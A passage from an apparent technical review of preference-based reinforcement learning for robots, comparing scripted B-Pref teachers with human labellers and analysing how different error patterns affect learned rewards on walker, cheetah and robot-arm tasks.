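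Showing whole trajectories avoids much of this guesswork. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses them partly to reduce errors from a wrong model of human preferences. The Driver, Tosser and Fetch studies also compared whole trajectories, so the difference between return and regret probably matters less there than in *S-EPOA*, *CLARIFY* and *STAIR*, which used clips of about a second. However, long videos take more time to watch, and each comparison still yields only one answer.

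Changing the question is the easiest of the three methods to try on robot videos because it requires no knowledge of the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest robotics for future work. Researchers could show two groups the same short clips and ask one about immediate outcomes and the other about decision-making. If the groups' answers differed most when the returns were close, some of the apparent noise in near ties would come from how people interpret the question.

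## Scripted teachers compared with real labellers

Researchers test most learning methods with scripted teachers, like the one Kadokawa and colleagues designed after the posture study. Early scripted teachers never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced five imperfect ones alongside a perfect "Oracle", and used them to test learning methods on two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Researchers still use adaptations of these teachers in 2026.

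### The steps of the B-Pref teacher

One program produces all six teachers. Given two clips, it takes these steps in order:

1. It skips the question if both clips have returns below a threshold.
2. If the returns differ by less than a second threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good. The learning program counts this as half a vote for each clip.
3. Otherwise, it adds up each clip's rewards again, and can give later frames more weight.
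4. It picks a clip using the Boltzmann formula.
5. It may reverse that choice at random.

The Oracle has both thresholds at zero, equal weights, an infinite β and no reversals. Each of the other teachers changes one setting:

| Teacher | Change from the Oracle |
|---|---|
| Skip | skip threshold above zero |
| Equal | "equally good" threshold above zero |
| Myopic | each frame counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
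| Stoc | β = 1 |
| Mistake | reverses 10% of its choices |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the robot improves. Each is 10% of what the robot currently earns in an average clip. If the robot averages 500 points over a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip earns 25 points on average and each threshold is 2.5 points.

The Skip teacher discards pairs in which both returns are low, not pairs that are nearly tied. With a threshold of 2.5, it would discard a pair with returns of 0.5 and 2.4 but would always pick the better of 25 and 25.1. Lee and colleagues reason that a person would reject a question when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, but the rule captures this only partly. According to the reward formula in *Residual Reward Models*, a quadruped that stands upright without moving earns half the maximum reward for walking. Two such clips would each have a return of about 25,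 and the threshold can never exceed 5, so the teacher would compare them as usual.

In the benchmark, the quadruped learned better from the Skip and Equal teachers than from the Oracle. Given the steps above, any benefit of skipping came from dropping pairs of poor clips. The Skip result is therefore not evidence that people should skip near ties, even though Lee and colleagues describe the skipped questions as ones with similar behaviours. The Equal result does concern near ties, and it suggests that telling the program two clips are equally good can be more useful than naming a winner by a tiny margin.

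In another test with the Equal teacher, the quadruped learned to walk better when questions were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random, even though disagreement led to more "equally good" answers. Near ties did little harm there, but the teacher recognised every one, whereas a person who had to choose would have guessed.

The Myopic teacher gives the most weight to the end of a clip. The last 10 frames of a 50-frame clip carry 65% of the total weight. For example, a robot in one clip might earn a point per frame for 30 frames, then fall and earn nothing. In another, it might earn nothing for 30 frames, then get up and earn a point per frame for the last 20. The first clip has the higher return, 30 against 20, but the teacher prefers the second because its weighted total is 8.8, against 1.2 for the first. People who care where a clip is heading, as the regret studies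 suggest many do, might well make the same choice.

### Where scripted mistakes fall

Two scripted teachers can have the same overall error rate but make their mistakes on very different questions. The Mistake teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on near ties, while the Stoc teacher errs mostly when the two returns are close. Other teachers err only on close pairs. The teacher in *S-EPOA* answers at random when the returns are close, and the one in *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) does so when they differ by less than a set share of the larger return, either 5% or 10%.

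The table shows how often each teacher, under these rules, would pick the clip with the lower return in two pairs of walker clips. Each clip can earn up to 50 points.

| Teacher | Returns of 25 and 26 | Returns of 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals (10%) | 10% | 10% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 27% | almost never |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Coin flip within 5% | 50% | never |

The Boltzmann rows look most like the human data. Random reversals at a constant rate don't fit, because labellers in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* matched the simulator less often as the gap shrank, and participants in the posture study made no mistakes at the largest gaps. Coin flips below a threshold do produce more errors at small gaps, but the change is too abrupt. The guesses in the dot-counting study suggest that people can often still tell close options apart to some extent.

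However, people sometimes make mistakes on obvious pairs, as did the participants in the delivery game who preferred hitting a sheep. A realistic teacher might therefore combine a Boltzmann curve with a small rate of random reversals. The B-Pref program allows this, but Lee and colleagues changed only one setting at a time to isolate each one's effect.

Mistakes on obvious pairs, like the single slip in the calibration example, are also much more misleading than mistakes on close ones. If a program uses β = 1, then under the true reward function the wrong answer is only 2.7 times less likely than the right one for 25 and 26, but about ten trillion times less likely for 10 and 40.

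*Residual Reward Models* reports tests with both kinds of error on a button-pressing task. PEBBLE, a widely used learning method, succeeded 72% of the time with a Boltzmann teacher. MRN, another method, succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and 2% when it reversed 15%. These figures fit the argument, but they don't isolate the effect of the kind of error, because the methods differ and MRN trained for longer.

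Setting β = 1 for the Boltzmann teacher produces a different amount of noise on each benchmark because the reward scales differ. Meta-World gives up to 10 points per step, and Lee and colleagues used 25-step clips there, so the maximum for a clip is 250 points. If two clips differ by 2% of that maximum, the gap is 5 points and the teacher errs 0.7% of the time. The same relative difference between two walker clips is 1 point, and the teacher errs 27% of the time. A method may therefore appear to cope better with noise on Meta-World's arm tasks only because the teacher made fewer mistakes.

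### How the threshold can favour a method

Driss and colleagues cite the Equal teacher as the model for their coin flips, but that teacher gives each clip half a vote in a near tie. The two rules have the same average effect on the reward network when there are many near ties, because half of the coin flips favour each clip. When there are only a few near ties, the flips may not balance, so they add noise that half votes don't.

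A threshold set as a share of the return also makes the teacher less useful as the robot improves. At a setting of 10%, the teacher chooses at random between any two walker clips with returns between 45 and 50. Once a robot walks well consistently, the teacher answers nearly every question about its recent behaviour at random, yet it always correctly ranks two poor clips with returns of 1 and 1.2. None of the human studies suggests that people judge bad walking more precisely than good walking.

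This rule probably favours the method that Driss and colleagues propose, which trains three robots at once. One maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving distinctively, provided their estimated return stays within 10% of the first robot's. Pairing clips from different robots gives the teacher larger differences to judge.

With a perfect teacher, *PB²* did about as well as QPA, an earlier method that asks about the robot's current behaviour. With coin flips at the 10% setting, its walker reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The result shows that varied behaviour helps when errors depend on the difference in return, but no person labelled the pairs, so whether people would find them easier is untested.

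### Human answers in *Few-Shot Preference Learning*

A scripted teacher reads rewards directly from the simulator, so it can rank even clips that look identical to people. Because of such clips, Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions and chose more questions at random. They also let the robot train for longer between rounds of questions. They did not test these changes separately, so their results don't show how much skipping helped by itself.

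The main human experiment had one labeller, an expert who knew both the learning method and the benchmarks. For each of four tasks, the labeller trained four robots at the same time, two with the new method and two with PEBBLE. Sessions took from 22 minutes to about an hour. The labeller seldom skipped comparisons and mostly agreed with the simulator. On the two harder tasks, closing a window and closing a door, they skipped less and agreed more with the new method. PEBBLE never learned to close the window but made some progress on the door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it.

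Most of the new method's training data came from scripted answers. For the window and door tasks, Hejna and Sadigh first trained the reward network on 250 variations of other tasks, with 6,000 scripted comparisons for each, or 1.5 million in total. They then adapted the network using around a hundred or fewer answers from the human labeller. The experiment shows that a person can steer a robot with a practical number of answers after this pretraining, but it is much weaker evidence about learning from human answers alone. PEBBLE had no such pretraining, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which makes better use of human answers.

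### Agreement and the trained robot

The same paper reports how agreement with a scripted teacher relates to the quality of the trained robot. Four users each trained two robots, giving 48 answers per robot, on a task in which a jointed arm must reach an unknown target. For each question, the simulator supplied the answer of a perfect scripted teacher, called the Oracle. The match rate is how often the user and the Oracle agreed about the same clips.

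All four users got a better robot from the new method than from PEBBLE. With the new method, performance held up well until agreement fell below 75%, then declined. This cut-off is rough because it comes from one robot per user, and 75% agreement measured on 48 answers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Low agreement could also be partly a result of poor learning. If the robot learns badly at first, the clips it supplies for the next questions may all look similar, which makes those questions harder and lowers the match rate.

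The walker test in *CLARIFY* avoids this loop because its clips came from a fixed set. The method with the higher match rate in that test also produced the better robot, but the two methods selected different pairs of clips, and one method's pairs may have been more informative. A cleaner test would train one robot on human answers and another on scripted answers to the same pairs, using the same learning method.

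### When most people prefer the lower return

Five volunteers labelled clips for *Residual Reward Models*, in which a robot arm learned to open a window. Each training run used 400 questions, 20 at a time, whereas the scripted teacher had answered 5,000 or more on the other arm tasks. The volunteers received a description of the task and a short practice round. They could press the space bar to record a tie, but the researchers asked them to avoid ties and to use the displayed returns as a tiebreaker.

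The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE. Its reward function started from a hand-written rule that rewarded the gripper for being close to the object. People's answers only had to correct that rule, which probably made wrong answers less damaging.

A scripted teacher cannot easily reproduce the examples in which most volunteers preferred the lower-return clip. A Boltzmann teacher with any positive β picks the higher-return clip more than half the time, and a teacher that reverses 10% of its choices still picks it 90% of the time. Among the six B-Pref teachers, only Myopic can consistently prefer the lower-return clip, and only when most of the higher-return clip's reward came early. None of the six marks down a high-return movement for looking clumsy.

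The paper doesn't report how often this happened or the overall match rate. This disagreement may have had little effect on the robot's score, since the researchers scored it on whether the window opened, and a graceful movement can open a window as well as a clumsy one. Measuring the simulator's return instead would have penalised the volunteers' preferences more heavily.

### Standards that change during a session

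Scripted teachers apply the same reward function throughout, but people may not. In Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE*, 50 evaluators watched a program learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They rated its play continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten in the others, and their ratings of nearly identical play varied widely. Ji and Chen suggest that the ratings changed over time because people reward exploration at first and later expect results.

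The evidence for this explanation is mostly visual. It consists of plots that place similar stretches of play close together and colour them by rating, and a set of examples from one evaluator. The paper does not report how often people contradicted themselves. Tiredness or wandering attention could produce similar plots.

These were also real-time ratings of single stretches of gameplay, so they don't show that people would contradict themselves when comparing two robot videos. A comparison may even cancel out a change in standards, because someone who has become stricter would judge both clips more harshly and could still prefer the same one.

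*Pref-GUIDE* converts ratings into comparisons, but it compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has probably not moved much. It treats two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. Removing either rule led to worse play.

The results also depended on the quality of the labellers. With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this conversion worked better than learning from the raw ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, it worked slightly worse than the raw ratings in the treasure hunt. Combining votes from reward networks trained on each person's answers removed that disadvantage. A test with a single scripted teacher can't reveal this problem because it has no differences between labellers.

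### What the 2026 tests assume

Two papers from 2026 use more varied scripted teachers. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) kept the overall error rate fixed and varied which questions the teacher got wrong. Their main learning method was RIME, which filters out or reverses answers that strongly contradict its own predictions. The table shows the average return of five robots for three of the error patterns.

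| Which answers were wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong | Cheetah, 10% wrong | Cheetah, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Mostly those about similar clips | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Those with the smallest predicted gap | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |

At the 10% error rate, errors linked to clip content led to lower returns than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight patterns and three robots. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the collapse in the cheetah's return in the last row is much clearer.

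The teacher in that row selects the pairs for which the reward network predicts the smallest gap, and always gives the wrong answer for them. A person who struggles with near ties behaves differently, because someone who couldn't tell the clips apart would be right about half of the time. The network can also be wrong about which pairs are close. Early in training, it might predict a near tie between a robot that is running and one that has fallen over, and this teacher would then prefer the fallen one.

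The similarity pattern is closer to human behaviour, but it also overstates human error. In Li and colleagues' example formula, the chance of a wrong answer rises to 100% as the clips become more alike. Even so, the walker did better with these errors than with random ones at the 40% rate. This makes sense if similar clips usually have similar returns, because confusing them does little harm.

Answers from an AI model gave mixed support for this. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL, comparing images from a pole-balancing task, got 46% of pairs wrong, mostly when the images were similar. A controller trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained on answers with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. Two larger versions got 7% and 1% of pairs wrong, and their answers produced worse controllers than random errors did. Li and colleagues ran the larger versions only once each, and they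 leave studies with people to future work.

The choice of error pattern also changed which learning method looked best. RIME did not come first in 94% of the cheetah tests, 63% of the walker tests and 56% of the quadruped tests, even though the other methods could not filter out errors. A researcher who tested only random errors could therefore recommend a different method from one who tested errors on similar clips.

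Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users with different tastes instead of one. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as stability and energy use, and labelled 50 or 100 single clips as good if their weighted score exceeded 0.5 and bad otherwise. The method sorts users into a few groups and trains one robot for each group, so that users with similar tastes can make up for one another's missing or mistaken labels.

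For the noisy tests, the researchers adapted the five B-Pref weaknesses to good-or-bad labels and drew one at random for every label. This changed 16% of the labels in one setting and 28% in the other. The method still generally outperformed both a single shared robot and a separate robot for each user.

These simulated users differ from the people in the earlier studies in ways that probably help the method. They all judge by the same three features, while the window-opening volunteers responded to clumsiness that the simulator's reward left out. Their cut-off for "good" stays at 0.5, while the game evaluators' standards seemed to shift within minutes. Because each label gets its own randomly chosen weakness, a simulated user's errors partly cancel out. A real person who judges clips by how they end would probably do so every time. The method could then group that person with others who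 share the habit, and pooling their answers would reinforce the error.
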